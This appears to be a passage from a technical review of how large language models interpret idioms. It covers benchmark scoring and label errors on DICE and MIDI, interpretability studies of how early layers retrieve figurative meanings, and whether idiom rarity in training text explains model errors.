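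That doesn't follow, because anyone who makes occasional mistakes will score lower when one mistake fails the whole set. If a model gets 88% of sentences right and its errors are random, its chance of getting all five sentences in a set right is 0.88^5, or about 53%. Llama 3.1 405B did better than that. GPT-4o's overall accuracy was 84%, so random errors would give it a strict score of about 43%, but it got 48.6%. Both models' errors seem to cluster on certain idioms, which would happen if some idioms are harder than others. A person who was right 95% of the time, with random errors, would score about 77%. Mi and colleagues give no human score for comparison.

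Strict scores this high are evidence that the models used something besides the phrase. A model that used only the phrase would give every sentence for an idiom the same label, so half its answers would be wrong and its strict score would be zero. Guessing separately for each sentence would score a few per cent. DICE can't show how much of the rest comes from understanding the sentence and how much from its length or style.

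The other half of Mi and colleagues' argument is stronger. They expected a model with a firm grasp of context to give much the same answers however they worded the question, but the models often didn't. Across three equivalent wordings, the strict score had a standard deviation of almost 10 points for GPT-4o and 12 points for Llama 3 70B. Unclear instructions could still explain part of this variation. After a single worked example, which showed "play with fire" in both senses, GPT-4o's strict score rose from 48.6% to 63.5% and varied much less, though Llama 3.1 405B gained only three points. One example can hardly have taught GPT-4o much about hundreds of other idioms, so it probably helped by making the task clearer. An idiom's frequency had no consistent effect on accuracy.

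### When the label is wrong

Some answers marked wrong on DICE are valid. *Stands to Reason* (Phelps, Wilkens and colleagues, 2025) tested models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which write out a chain of thought before answering. The three larger ones had F1 scores of about 0.86, similar to the best ordinary model in the study. Three of the researchers then read 15 DICE answers from each model that had been marked wrong. They judged six (40%) valid for each of the 14B and 70B models and seven (47%) for the 32B model, because the label was wrong or the sentence was ambiguous.

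Phelps and colleagues stress that this doesn't mean a large share of DICE's labels are bad. A model that makes few mistakes will disagree with the labels mainly where the labels are doubtful. Their two smallest models made many more mistakes, and none of those sampled was a valid answer.

Even so, a few bad labels have a large effect on a strict score. The larger models disagreed with the labels on about 14% of the sentences. If about 40% of those disagreements were valid, roughly 6% of the sentences have doubtful labels, and the models' real accuracy was closer to 92% than 86%. A perfect reader would disagree with those 6% of labels and, if they were spread evenly over the collection, would get a strict score of only about 73%. These figures are extrapolated from samples of 15 and from other models, so they can't be used to correct the scores of GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 405B. But they suggest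 that the gap between 60% and a realistic maximum is much smaller than it looks.

Most of the doubtful sentences are in the figurative half of DICE, which comes largely from MAGPIE. The problem also occurs outside these collections. One of RoBERTa's most confident errors in *IdiomX* is on a sentence that begins "At first blush, the committee's reputation". The sentence is labeled literal, but RoBERTa classified it as figurative, which seems to be correct.

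### Asking about the use or the meaning

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B showed no figurative bias on DICE, while GPT-5.2, a newer model, showed a strong one on MIDI. The languages differ, since DICE is entirely in English and MIDI has no English, but the difference in questions could matter more. The DICE question is whether a phrase is used figuratively or literally, which signals that it might be literal. The MIDI question is about what the phrase means, and it doesn't include that hint. Testing the same model with both questions on the same sentences would show how much the wording contributes, but neither study did this.

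MIDI may be the more realistic test of ordinary use in one respect, since people who write to a chatbot about a real bucket don't usually say that they mean it literally. But they don't usually ask it to define the phrase either, so a model that fails MIDI's question might still reply sensibly about the bucket.

A small study by Pagliai, *(Don't) Take This Literally*, used test material closer to conversation and found the opposite error. Pagliai gave GPT-5 mini and GPT-4.1 mini short dialogues built around 16 Italian idioms. In one dialogue, a speaker says that a pipe has burst and the bathroom floor is soaked. The other replies with an idiom that literally means "make water from all sides" and adds, "make sure you have large buckets". The models rated how acceptable the reply was from 1 to 7, and Pagliai compared their ratings with those of 42 people.

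In literal contexts like this one, the models ranked the replies in roughly the same order as people did, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.73. GPT-5 mini gave higher ratings than people overall, and Pagliai concludes that the models seem to accept literal continuations too readily. This is hard to reconcile with a general bias towards the figurative meaning. However, the reply mentions buckets, so the models could accept the literal reading without having to find it themselves.

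## What happens inside a model when it reads an idiom?

If models misread literal uses of an idiom because its usual meaning overrides the literal one, both readings should be detectable inside the model. Researchers have looked for both in small open models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect and change. In these models, the figurative reading appears within the first few layers, even after a sentence that points to the literal one, and the literal reading remains present too.

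### Layers, heads and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Llama 3.2 1B, the small Meta model in the most detailed study of idioms, has 16 layers, numbered from 0 to 15. The model keeps a list of 2,048 numbers for every token. Each list starts out the same wherever the token occurs, and every layer then adds something to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. For token *i* at layer ℓ, the update is:

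$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here *x* is the running total, *a* is what the layer's attention sublayer adds and *m* is what its feed-forward sublayer, or MLP, adds.

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens through several heads working in parallel. Each head computes a "query" for the current token and a "key" and a "value" for every token it can draw on. The better a token's key matches the query, the more of its value the head copies. The MLP then transforms each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token.

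Attention lets a model use only the current word and the words before it. The numbers that represent "kick" in "kick the bucket" therefore can't reflect the word "bucket", and the model can't identify the idiom until it reaches the last word.

Researchers use two main methods to find out which components help a model process idioms. In a knockout, they replace what a component adds with zero or an average, then check how the output changes. If figurative continuations become less likely, the component was helping to produce them. In activation patching, they run the model on two sentences and copy some of the numbers it computes from one run into the other. If they copy numbers from "kick the bucket" into "kick the container" and the model then continues as if someone had died, those numbers must have carried some of that meaning.

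### Early evidence from translation and recall

Some of the first detailed evidence came from translation models. Dankers, Lucas and Titov (2022), in *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?*, ran about 37,000 sentences from MAGPIE through models that translate English into seven European languages. They counted a translation as word for word if it contained a literal translation of one of the idiom's keywords, usually a noun. By that measure, the models translated between 76% and 82% of figurative uses word for word, depending on the language. Some idioms have a word-for-word equivalent in the other language, so not all of these translations were wrong, but the models tended to build an idiom's meaning from its individual words.

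The models paraphrased a minority of the figurative uses, and their internal processing differed in those cases. A translation model has an encoder, which reads the English, and a decoder, which writes the translation. In the encoder, the idiom's words attended more to one another and less to the rest of the sentence. The decoder also drew less on the idiom's noun than it did for literal uses. Dankers and colleagues conclude that the models translate an idiom properly when they treat it as a single unit. The reduced attention to context is a little surprising, since context shows whether the phrase is figurative.

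To test for a causal link, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict, from the numbers the encoder produced, whether the model would paraphrase an idiom or translate it word for word. They then removed the information the classifiers relied on and repeated the translations. On average, 27% to 40% of an idiom's paraphrased translations became word-for-word ones. For example, the Dutch translation of "we don't see eye to eye" had correctly conveyed that the speakers disagreed, but after the change it read that they saw "no eye against eye".

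However, removing information about how common the idiom's words are had nearly the same effect, at 27% to 34%, and in German and Swedish the two figures were equal. The experiment is therefore better evidence that idiomatic translations are fragile than that the researchers had found where the model represents figurative meaning. Dankers and colleagues also interpret the word-frequency result as a sign of this fragility.

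In *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 and BERT recall an idiom's wording. They collected 814 English idioms whose last word is hard to guess without knowing the phrase, such as "make a mountain out of a molehill". The larger of their two GPT-2 models completed 392 of them. At each layer, they converted the residual stream into next-word probabilities, as if that layer were the last.

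For memorised idioms, the right word first climbed to the top of the model's ranking of possible next words while its probability stayed low. In the larger GPT-2, this took about 20 of the 36 layers. The word's probability then rose steeply, ending above 0.6 on average, compared with about 0.2 for the predicted word in idioms the model hadn't memorised and in ordinary Wikipedia text. The same two phases appeared when the smaller GPT-2 completed facts it had memorised, so they seem to be typical of recall in general rather than specific to idioms.

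Haviv and colleagues also set most of the MLP output to zero, in up to three neighbouring layers at a time. In the first layer of the smaller GPT-2, this changed the predicted word for each of 100 memorised idioms. The effect fell sharply over the first ten of the model's 24 layers, and changes in the upper layers rarely altered the word. They conclude that the model retrieves memorised phrases in its early layers. But they ran this test only on memorised idioms, and damage to the first layer might disrupt ordinary text just as badly.

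This experiment also doesn't test whether the model understands the idiom. The model only has to predict "molehill" from the words before it, whereas understanding the idiom requires interpreting the complete phrase.

### Retrieving the figurative reading

Huang and colleagues looked at that later stage in *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*. They took 245 idioms whose literal readings people had rated as plausible and put each one into a sentence that breaks off before giving a reason, such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". A model that reads the idiom figuratively is likely to continue with "old" or "sick", while one that reads it literally is more likely to continue with "angry" or "mad".

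To find suitable words for each idiom, they had the much larger Llama 3.3 70B write a figurative paraphrase ("He would die because he was so") and a literal one ("He would kick the container because he was so"). They then compared how strongly that model favoured each possible next token after the two paraphrases. The 20 tokens that the figurative paraphrase favoured most, relative to the literal one, became the figurative set, *C_f*. The 20 at the other extreme became the literal set, *C_l*. The scores for a sentence *s* are the total probabilities that the model under study gives to each set:

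$$F(s) = \sum_{c \in C_f} p(c \mid s), \qquad L(s) = \sum_{c \in C_l} p(c \mid s)$$

The word sets are rough. For "They were up the creek because they were a", the figurative words include "threat" and "mess" but also "new", "few" and "day", which have nothing to do with being in trouble. Words like these probably add noise to the scores rather than create a false effect.

Oh and colleagues first knocked out each sublayer at the idiom's tokens, replacing its output with the average over all the idiom sentences. Among the attention sublayers, knocking out layer 1 produced the largest gap between the two scores, lowering F by 0.30 and raising L by 0.16. Knocking out the MLPs in layers 0 to 2 also lowered F substantially and raised L. From layer 4 onwards, knockouts at the idiom had almost no effect. Early attention therefore seems to combine the idiom's words, and early MLPs seem to turn the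 combination into the figurative reading. Both also seem to suppress the literal reading.

They ran the same knockouts on the two paraphrases. Removing the MLP at layer 0 did a lot of damage to every kind of sentence, so that sublayer does general work. Removing it at layer 1 did significantly less damage to "die" and "kick the container" than to "kick the bucket", which shows that the idiom depends more on the layer 1 MLP. Tests of models' answers seldom compare an idiom with a literal paraphrase in this way. The result doesn't show that this step is difficult. A transformer puts every token through every layer, so retrieving a figurative meaning this way takes no extra time.

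The researchers then knocked out attention heads one at a time and picked the 20 whose removal most reliably lowered F and raised L. All but two were in layers 0 to 3. To test whether these heads and the early MLPs are enough to produce a figurative reading, the researchers copied the outputs of these components from the idiom sentence into the literal paraphrase. On average, F rose by 0.17 and L fell by 0.29. Copying the outputs of random components instead changed F by -0.008 and L by -0.005.

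That control is weaker than it looks because 16 of the 20 random heads listed in the paper are in layer 4 or later, where changes at the idiom's tokens make little difference anyway. Random heads from layers 0 to 3 would have been a fairer test of whether the chosen heads are special. The result is stronger evidence that early processing carries the figurative reading than that particular heads specialise in it.

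The effect also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.49 in the change in F. F is a sum of probabilities, so it can rise by at most 1. If it had never fallen, an average rise of 0.17 would allow a standard deviation of at most about 0.38. So the patch must have made the figurative words less likely in some sentences.

### Two routes to the next word

In these sentences, the token right after the idiom is "because". Oh and colleagues compared the model's internal state at that token with a separate embedding model's representations of the figurative and literal paraphrases. After layer 4, the state was closer to the figurative paraphrase.

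Patching gave some support to the idea that "because" passes on the figurative reading. Replacing its numbers with those from the figurative paraphrase raised F by up to 0.17 and lowered L by up to 0.09. Using numbers from the literal paraphrase raised L by up to 0.13 and lowered F by up to 0.10. These effects came mostly from layers 4 to 10. Oh and colleagues read the pattern as evidence that this route mainly carries the figurative meaning, but the two sets of effects are not very different in size. The results show more clearly that changing the numbers at "because" can push the prediction toward either reading.

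There is stronger evidence for a second route, in which later tokens attend directly to the idiom, bypassing "because". To isolate this route, the researchers replaced the numbers at the idiom with those from a paraphrase and restored the original numbers at "because". Removing the literal reading from the direct route lowered L by up to 0.25 and raised F by up to 0.20. Removing the figurative reading changed each score by at most 0.10. The direct route therefore seems to carry mostly the literal reading.

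A model that can't look ahead benefits from keeping both the literal and figurative readings available. A sentence that begins "when I kicked the bucket" might continue "it fell over", and a model that had discarded the literal reading would have trouble with that continuation.

### When the context comes first

In another experiment, a sentence before the idiom showed which reading was right. "His breath rattled after every step" points to dying, and "The vending machine ate his coins" points to an actual kick. Oh and colleagues kept only cases where the context moved the model's predictions in the right direction, then repeated the knockouts at the idiom. The table gives the largest changes they report in early layers. Within a table row, the changes in F and L may come from different layers.

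| Context before the idiom | Sublayer knocked out | Change in F | Change in L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative | MLP | -0.62 | +0.66 |
| Figurative | Attention | -0.33 | +0.48 |
| Literal | MLP | -0.33 | +0.09 |
| Literal | Attention | -0.32 | +0.16 |

Even after a literal context, the early layers were still retrieving the figurative reading. F fell by 0.33, so the figurative words must have started with at least 33% of the probability on average, even though the preceding sentence supported the literal reading.

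Slightly later layers normally help the literal reading, apparently by bringing in information from the surrounding words. When Oh and colleagues knocked out attention in layers 3 to 7 after a literal context, F went up and L went down, the reverse of the early-layer result.

To check that attention was using the context, they kept the queries of the idiom's tokens but replaced the keys and values with those from a run with the opposite context, so that the idiom's tokens attended to that context instead. The predictions moved towards the reading that fitted the new context. When the original context was figurative, the swap had an effect from layer 0, with further peaks at layers 2 to 3 and at layer 6. When it was literal, the effect came in layers 2 to 6.

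Context therefore influences this model's retrieval of an idiom's usual meaning from the start, but when the phrase is literal, later attention still has to correct the result. A correction that is too weak could produce the figurative bias found in tests of larger models. The study can't confirm this explanation because it excluded the cases in which context failed to shift the model's interpretation in the right direction. A direct test would compare attention in layers 3 to 7 between sentences that a model gets right and ones it gets wrong.

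### Eight idioms in another model

*Anatomy of an Idiom* (Gomes, 2025) used a different method on Google's Gemma 2 2B and also found the figurative meaning in the early layers. Gomes compared the model's internal state at the end of "That was a piece of cake" with its state at the end of "That was easy", using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. By layer 4, the similarity was about 0.6. For altered versions, such as "a slice of cake", it stayed below about 0.45.

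Gomes then replaced the connections between attention heads and the residual stream one by one with those from an altered phrase, and recorded which replacements changed the similarity. This method, called path patching, shows which connections between tokens the figurative meaning depends on. For "a piece of cake", all the important exchanges between tokens happened in layers 0 to 2, but the figurative meaning didn't appear until layers 3 and 4. The model seems to combine information from the words first and compute their joint meaning afterwards, much as Oh and colleagues describe. Nearly all of this happened at the idiom's last word, which makes sense because "a piece of" could end in many other ways.

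One attention head in layer 2 was important for six of the eight idioms Gomes studied. It had the largest effect on "kicked the bucket", where patching it lowered the similarity to "He died" by 0.20. It had no significant effect on "a piece of cake" or "rocket science".

Gomes found that a head that handles many idioms was responding to particular pairs of words, and found no universal "idiom direction". Gomes compared the head's queries and keys across four idioms with the same grammar. The query for "music" scored 81 with the key for "faced", 40 with "hit", 8 with "kicked" and 0 with "missed". The query for "bucket" scored 72 with "kicked", 50 with "hit" and 10 with "missed". If other models work this way, such heads will be of little use for an idiom that a model has never learned, and the model would have to get the meaning from context or from the words themselves.

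Gomes also found that early processing changes what later heads attend to, and calls this effect "augmented reception". For example, replacing "the" with "a" in "kicked the bucket" changed the query at "bucket" enough to affect how the layer 2 head attended to "kicked".

These details come from eight well-known idioms in one model, and Gomes acknowledges using some judgement to choose the cut-off for an important connection. The study also measures meaning by similarity, which can mislead. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) followed words such as "bank" through three models. The internal states for the two senses differed most in the middle layers and then became more alike, yet the resulting predictions differed most in the final layers. A high similarity in one layer therefore doesn't guarantee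 that the model will treat two phrases alike. The same caution applies to Oh and colleagues' comparison at "because", but not to their knockouts, which measure changes in the predictions.

### Is an idiom stored like a long word?

Even a single word often reaches a language model as several tokens, so the model has to assemble the word's meaning from pieces, a process researchers call detokenization. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) describes detokenization as a core process in language models and proposes that they have an "inner lexicon" of whole words, from which they retrieve a word's representation after reading its pieces. Oh and colleagues suggest that early layers do the same for idioms, compressing "kick the bucket" into one figurative unit.

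Models combine the pieces of a word in a similar way. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) artificially split single-token words, such as "poor" into "po" and "or", then patched activations between successful and failed splits. In Llama 2 7B, attention in layer 1 carried a signal from the first piece to the last, and the MLP combined that signal with the last piece to form the word. Transferring layer 1's attention output at the last piece from a successful split to a failed one closed 53% of the gap between them. Words split into six pieces needed more layers, but the model had still mostly combined them by layer 6 of 32.

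Busigin and Pinter found the same two stages in twelve models from eight families. How many layers the process took depended on how a model represents word order. It took one to five layers in models that encode relative position with a method called RoPE, such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma. It took five to ten in models that learn a separate representation for each position, such as GPT-2. This might partly explain why the "early" layers in Haviv and colleagues' study of GPT-2 extend much further into the model than those in Oh and colleagues' study of Llama, although the two studies also measured different things.

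The evidence that idioms are stored as units is weaker. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) found that in the early layers of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, the last token of a long word or a name loses information about the individual tokens. The paper suggests that idioms such as "break a leg" may also be vocabulary items, but this finding concerns words and names. An idiom can't be stored in quite the same way as a name if the model also needs its literal reading. A reader can usually follow a sentence without recovering "north" from "northeastern", but sometimes needs the literal meaning of "bucket" in "kick the bucket".

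### What small models can show about large ones

Oh and colleagues repeated their main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and on two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They report the same pattern of early retrieval and two competing routes in all three. These results and Gomes's work on Gemma make it unlikely that the pattern is peculiar to one small model, but they don't establish that much larger models work the same way. A larger model could use its extra layers to process context more thoroughly, or it could learn idioms so well that the figurative reading becomes harder to override.

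Outside researchers can't read or change the internal states of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so any account of why these models miss literal uses is an inference from much smaller models. Size alone doesn't prevent this kind of study. Scott and colleagues' largest model had 32 billion parameters, and *The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026) applied activation patching to metaphors in models that included Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B.

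Researchers can also find a mechanism without being able to correct it. When Almheiri and colleagues altered the residual stream of two small models to improve the models' answers about idioms, average accuracy rose by less than one percentage point.

The sentence template also limits the results. Every sentence that Oh and colleagues tested has "because" straight after the idiom, and every prediction concerns a reason. "Because" may favour the figurative reading just by being the first token after the idiom, in which case a full stop or "and" should do the same. It might also matter that "because" introduces an explanation, which could make the model settle on an interpretation of what happened. With only one template, the study can't separate these possibilities. Nor can it show what happens when the evidence for a literal reading comes after the idiom, as in "he kicked the bucket and water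 went everywhere".

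## How rare are idioms in training and academic text, and does rarity explain the errors?

The few studies that check find that an idiom's frequency alone is a poor guide to how well language models handle it. Rarity is a common explanation for models' mistakes because a model can retrieve an idiom's figurative meaning only if it has learned that meaning from its training text, and academic and other formal writing may avoid idioms. Most individual idioms are rare, but developers train English models on so much text that even an uncommon idiom will usually have appeared thousands of times. Rarity explains more of the mistakes in languages with little digital text.

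### Single idioms are rare, but idioms are common

In *The college idiom*, Minugh counted the idioms in 3,738,946 words from 288 student newspapers that were online in 1999. About three-quarters of the newspapers were American. Minugh searched for the main words of the 3,485 idioms in the Collins COBUILD idiom dictionary, then read the results and kept only the figurative uses. For example, "cashed in their chips" counted only if it meant that someone had died.

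The search found 5,439 idioms, about one every 690 words, or one every two or three pages of a typical book. Of these, 488 weren't in the dictionary, and Minugh noticed them only while looking for other idioms. Without them, the rate is one every 755 words.

Any particular idiom is much rarer. Minugh quotes the dictionary's editors as saying that nearly a third of its idioms occur less than once per 10 million words in the collection of English texts they used. Someone who read a 100,000-word novel every week would come across such an idiom less than once in about two years.

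Some of the idioms people find most memorable are this rare. Lancaster University's *Where is my favourite idiom?*, part of a frequency dictionary of British English, puts "cry over spilt milk" and "like a bull in a china shop" below 0.1 occurrences per million words, or one per 10 million. "Spill the beans" is more common, at between 0.39 and 1.08 per million in the five collections that Minugh compares. The highest figure comes from the student newspapers and is based on only about four occurrences.

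Most idioms are rare, but there are thousands of them, so idioms as a class can still be common. The student newspapers contained 1,422 different idioms. More than half of the idioms in the dictionary never appeared, while "keep in mind" and "bear in mind" together occurred 61 times. In a sample from 50 of the papers, idioms were more frequent in editorials (about one every 350 words) than in news reports (about one every 960), although each figure is based on no more than 50 idioms.

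### How often a model meets a rare idiom

Multiplying an idiom's rate by the number of words in a model's training text gives an estimate of how many times the idiom appears there. The table shows these estimates for three rates and three amounts of text.

| Rate of the idiom | 1 billion words | 100 billion words | 10 trillion words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once per million words | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10 million |
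| Once per 10 million words | 100 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| Once per billion words | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |

The right-hand column is within a few multiples of real training sizes. Mi, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Idiomaticity Decomposability Hypothesis*, studied two open models, OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B, trained on 4 trillion and 5.93 trillion tokens. An English token averages about three-quarters of a word, so if all the training text were English prose, it would contain roughly 3 trillion words for OLMo 2 and 4.4 trillion for OLMo 3. An idiom that occurs once per 10 million words would then appear about 300,000 times in OLMo 2's training text and 440,000 times in OLMo 3's.

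Some of those appearances would be of little use because they come from copies of the same page. Others would reveal little about the meaning. In "my grandfather kicked the bucket in May", for example, the phrase could refer to many things besides dying. But the web also contains dictionaries and lists that explain idioms, and a model may learn more from a few of those pages than from thousands of passing uses.

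Some idioms are far rarer than once per 10 million words. An idiom that occurs once per billion words would still appear 10,000 times in 10 trillion words, but in a language with only a billion words of digital text it would appear once, and a model would have little chance of learning it.

### Idioms in academic text

A model might see fewer idioms if much of its training text came from writing that avoids them, as academic writing is reputed to do. According to Miller's *The bottom line* (2020), many teachers and students, and many researchers who speak English as an additional language, believe that academic English doesn't use idioms at all.

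Academics do use idioms, at least in speech. Simpson and Mendis (2003), in *A Corpus-Based Study of Idioms in Academic Speech*, examined 197 hours of lectures, study groups and meetings at the University of Michigan, about 1.7 million words. They read at least half of the transcripts in full, then searched the whole collection for each idiom they had noted. They found 562 uses of 238 idioms, including "threw her for a loop" and "out of whack", or about 330 uses per million words. Lectures and other monologues had slightly more idioms per word than conversations did, and physical scientists and engineers used about as many as people in the humanities.

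That is less than a quarter of the rate in the student newspapers, but the definitions differ too much for a direct comparison. Simpson and Mendis left out phrases such as "trial and error" because their meaning is clear from the words. Miller counted such phrases and found 835 idioms per million words in British academic speech, according to the EAP Foundation, a website for students of academic English.

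The site also reproduces Miller's figures for individual idioms in academic speech and writing. A selection follows, in occurrences per million words:

| Idiom | Academic speech | Academic writing |
|---|---|---|
| on the other hand | 64.1 | 88.1 |
| in the light of | 5.4 | 35.0 |
| beg the question | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| bear in mind | 46.7 | 10.2 |
| at the end of the day | 15.0 | 1.4 |
| sit on the fence | 6.0 | 0.1 |
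| take on board | 7.8 | 0.0 |

The idioms common in academic writing are mostly phrases for organising an argument, while the more colourful ones appear mainly in speech. The list exaggerates this contrast because Miller chose its idioms for their frequency in speech, and two spoken occurrences seem to have been enough to qualify. All the spoken uses of "sit on the fence" came from two lectures or seminars. Some idioms are as common in academic writing as elsewhere. "Beg the question" occurs about 2.2 times per million words in both academic writing and Minugh's student newspapers, perhaps partly because it is a technical term in logic.

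Leonardi (2025), in *Idioms in Academic Writing*, looked for 43 idioms from Miller's research in 30 recent PhD theses and in work by undergraduate and master's students, all by native English speakers. Together, the idioms occurred about 190 times per million tokens in the theses and 133 times in the student work, and "on the other hand" accounted for about a third of each total. The doctoral students used more of these idioms overall but avoided some conversational ones, such as "pros and cons".

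Leonardi also found that theses in the humanities and social sciences used 31 of the 43 idioms, while those in the life sciences used 12 and those in the physical sciences and engineering used 10. These results are less reliable because the published rates are inconsistent. "On the other hand" has a rate of 62 per million in the theses as a whole but no more than 47 in any of the three subject groups, which is impossible. Because Leonardi looked only for preselected idioms, the study also can't show how common idioms are in academic writing overall.

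### Could academic text crowd idioms out?

The share of academic text varies widely across the training datasets that developers have described. Meta drew about 2.5% of the text for its first Llama model from a repository of scientific papers. Academic papers and abstracts make up more than a quarter of the Pile, an open collection that the research group EleutherAI released in 2020. OpenAI and Google don't publish the proportions for GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

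Even a large academic share would have a limited effect. If academic text makes up a share *s* of the training data, an idiom's overall rate is:

$$r = s \cdot r_{\text{academic}} + (1 - s) \cdot r_{\text{other}}$$

Suppose a quarter of a model's training text is academic and an idiom never occurs in it. The idiom's overall rate is then three-quarters of its rate in the rest of the text. That reduction is small compared with the differences between idioms, since some are more than a hundred times as frequent as others.

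No published study appears to have tested whether models trained on more academic text make more mistakes with idioms. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models on data with different proportions of academic text.

### Does frequency predict errors?

If rarity caused the errors, models should do worse on rarer idioms. Mi and colleagues checked this with DICE, their collection of English idioms used both figuratively and literally in the same form. They counted the idioms, including variants such as "kicked" and "kicking", in 52 billion words of web text as a stand-in for the models' training data. Most of the idioms occurred fewer than 200,000 times, or less than about four times per million words. For each of 13 models, they used linear regression to test whether accuracy changed with frequency.

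For nine of the models, accuracy had no consistent relationship with idiom frequency, because two opposite trends cancelled out. The models labelled more of the literal uses correctly when an idiom was more frequent, but fewer of the figurative ones.

The fall in figurative accuracy is the opposite of what we would expect if rarity explained the errors. Mi and colleagues suggest that models have seen the frequent phrases used both ways and, because they use context poorly, tend to fall back on the literal reading, though they say this needs further investigation. The counts include every use of a phrase, so a simpler explanation may be that some phrases are frequent because people often use them literally. A model that had learned this would have good reason to lean towards the literal reading. Counting only figurative uses would be a fairer test of whether rarity matters.

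In DICE, more exposure to a phrase went with better recognition of its literal uses. At least for English, this counts against one possible explanation for the figurative bias in MIDI, that models scored low on literal uses in Chinese, Japanese and Russian because they had learned the idioms' usual meanings too well.

DICE provides less evidence about very rare idioms. Mi and colleagues took their idioms from existing collections and limited the frequency range to avoid skewed results. If they used raw counts, as their description suggests, the regression treats an increase from 100 to 1,100 occurrences the same as one from 90,000 to 91,000, although the first probably matters much more for learning. The models only had to label a phrase as figurative or literal, which they could do correctly without working out what the idiom means.

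For the Llama models, the probability of the whole sentence was a better predictor. A language model gives a sentence *y* of *T* tokens a probability by multiplying together the probability of each token given those before it:

$$P(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The Llama models were more accurate on sentences to which they assigned higher probability, especially literal ones. For the Flan-T5 models, the relationship was negligible or reversed. A sentence's probability depends on its topic, its style and every word in it, so an unusual context may cause errors even when the idiom is common.

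Language models seem to handle rare word combinations fairly well in other tasks. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tested models' grammatical judgements with increasingly rare vocabulary. Overall accuracy fell by only 3.7 percentage points even when familiar word pairings had almost disappeared from the test sentences, although it fell far more on some grammatical constructions. But a model can apply general grammatical rules to words it has seldom seen together, while no such rule explains why "kick the bucket" means "die". Rarity should therefore make an opaque idiom harder to interpret than an equally rare literal phrase, whose meaning the model can still build from its words.

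### Following idioms through training

For most models, researchers can only estimate how often an idiom appeared in training. Mi, Atefi and colleagues could make a closer estimate for the OLMo models because the developers publish the training data. They used Infini-gram, a tool that counts exact strings in very large collections of text. It can't match different forms of a word, so they had to generate the variants themselves. They needed 56 queries for "break somebody's heart", combining four forms of "break", seven possessives such as "my" and "their", and two forms of "heart".

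They then examined 100 saved versions of each model from different points in its training. At each point, they compared the model's internal state for a sentence containing an idiom ("How have you weathered the storm?") with its state for a paraphrase ("How have you succeeded in getting through the difficult situation?"). A regression tested whether the similarity between the two depended on the idiom's frequency, its decomposability or its surprisal. Surprisal measures how unexpected a word *w* is after the words before it, *c*:

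$$\text{surprisal}(w) = -\log_2 P(w \mid c)$$

A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1, while a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10.

More frequent and more decomposable idioms were closer to their paraphrases, and idioms with higher surprisal were further from theirs. As training went on, the first two effects weakened slightly and the effect of surprisal grew slightly, although the paper describes all three as weakening. Mi, Atefi and colleagues conclude that frequency alone doesn't explain how the models' representations of idioms become stable, and that surprisal and decomposability explain it best. Their figures support the first conclusion better than the second, because the effect of frequency changed slightly more during training than the effect of surprisal did. All of these changes were tiny. An increase of one standard deviation in training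 progress changed each effect by 0.001 or less, while typical similarities were above 0.9 out of a maximum of 1.

The measure of decomposability is also doubtful. The researchers hid each word of an idiom in turn and recorded how much this changed the similarity between BERT's representations of the sentence and the paraphrase. In their worked examples, "rule of thumb" scores more than six times as high as "food for thought", though they present "food for thought" as more decomposable.

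A sentence containing an idiom and its paraphrase often share most of their words, so their representations could be very similar even if the model didn't understand the idiom. The study is evidence that frequency isn't the only influence on how a model represents idioms, but it didn't test whether the models misinterpret the rare ones.

### Idioms a model can complete

Counting how often an idiom appears in a corpus only indirectly shows whether a model has learned it. Kim and colleagues tested the models directly, treating an idiom as memorised if the model could supply its last word. The table shows GPT-4o's results on their multiple-choice questions about meaning. The last three columns cover only idioms suitable for the completion test.

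| Language | Right meaning, all idioms | Share memorised | Right meaning, memorised | Right meaning, not memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.1% | 67.2% | 96.4% | 90.4% |
| German | 88.1% | 49.5% | 92.2% | 85.6% |
| Chinese | 91.4% | 70.3% | 93.4% | 80.0% |
| Korean | 72.7% | 26.1% | 83.3% | 72.9% |
| Arabic | 72.9% | 27.3% | 81.0% | 73.9% |
| Turkish | 71.8% | 35.1% | 85.9% | 72.4% |

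GPT-4o completed and understood more idioms in English, German and Chinese than in the other three languages. But when Kim and colleagues compared models, those that completed the most idioms didn't understand the most. GPT-4o had the lowest completion rate of the four models in every language except German and Turkish, yet it was the most accurate at understanding idioms in English, German, Korean and Turkish.

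This is partly because the completion test was easier for the open models. Aya-Expanse and Qwen2.5 passed if the right word's first token was among their five most likely, whereas GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had five attempts at a temperature of zero. At that setting, a model gives its most likely answer nearly every time, so GPT-4o usually had to rank the right word first to pass.

The mismatch remains when models are given the same version of the test. DeepSeek-V3 completed more idioms than GPT-4o in all six languages but was less accurate about their meanings in four. Aya-Expanse completed more than Qwen2.5 in all six but was less accurate in five. A model's completion rate is therefore a poor guide to whether it understands more idioms than another model.

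Each of the four models was more accurate on idioms it had memorised than on others, in all six languages. The gap ranged from 3.8 percentage points (DeepSeek-V3 in Chinese) to 15.8 points (Qwen2.5 in English). GPT-4o chose the wrong meaning for 3.6% of the English idioms it had memorised and nearly three times as many, 9.6%, of those it couldn't complete. It still chose the right meaning for nine out of ten idioms it couldn't complete. It may have known some of them despite giving a different last word, and it could have guessed others from their words or by ruling out the wrong options.

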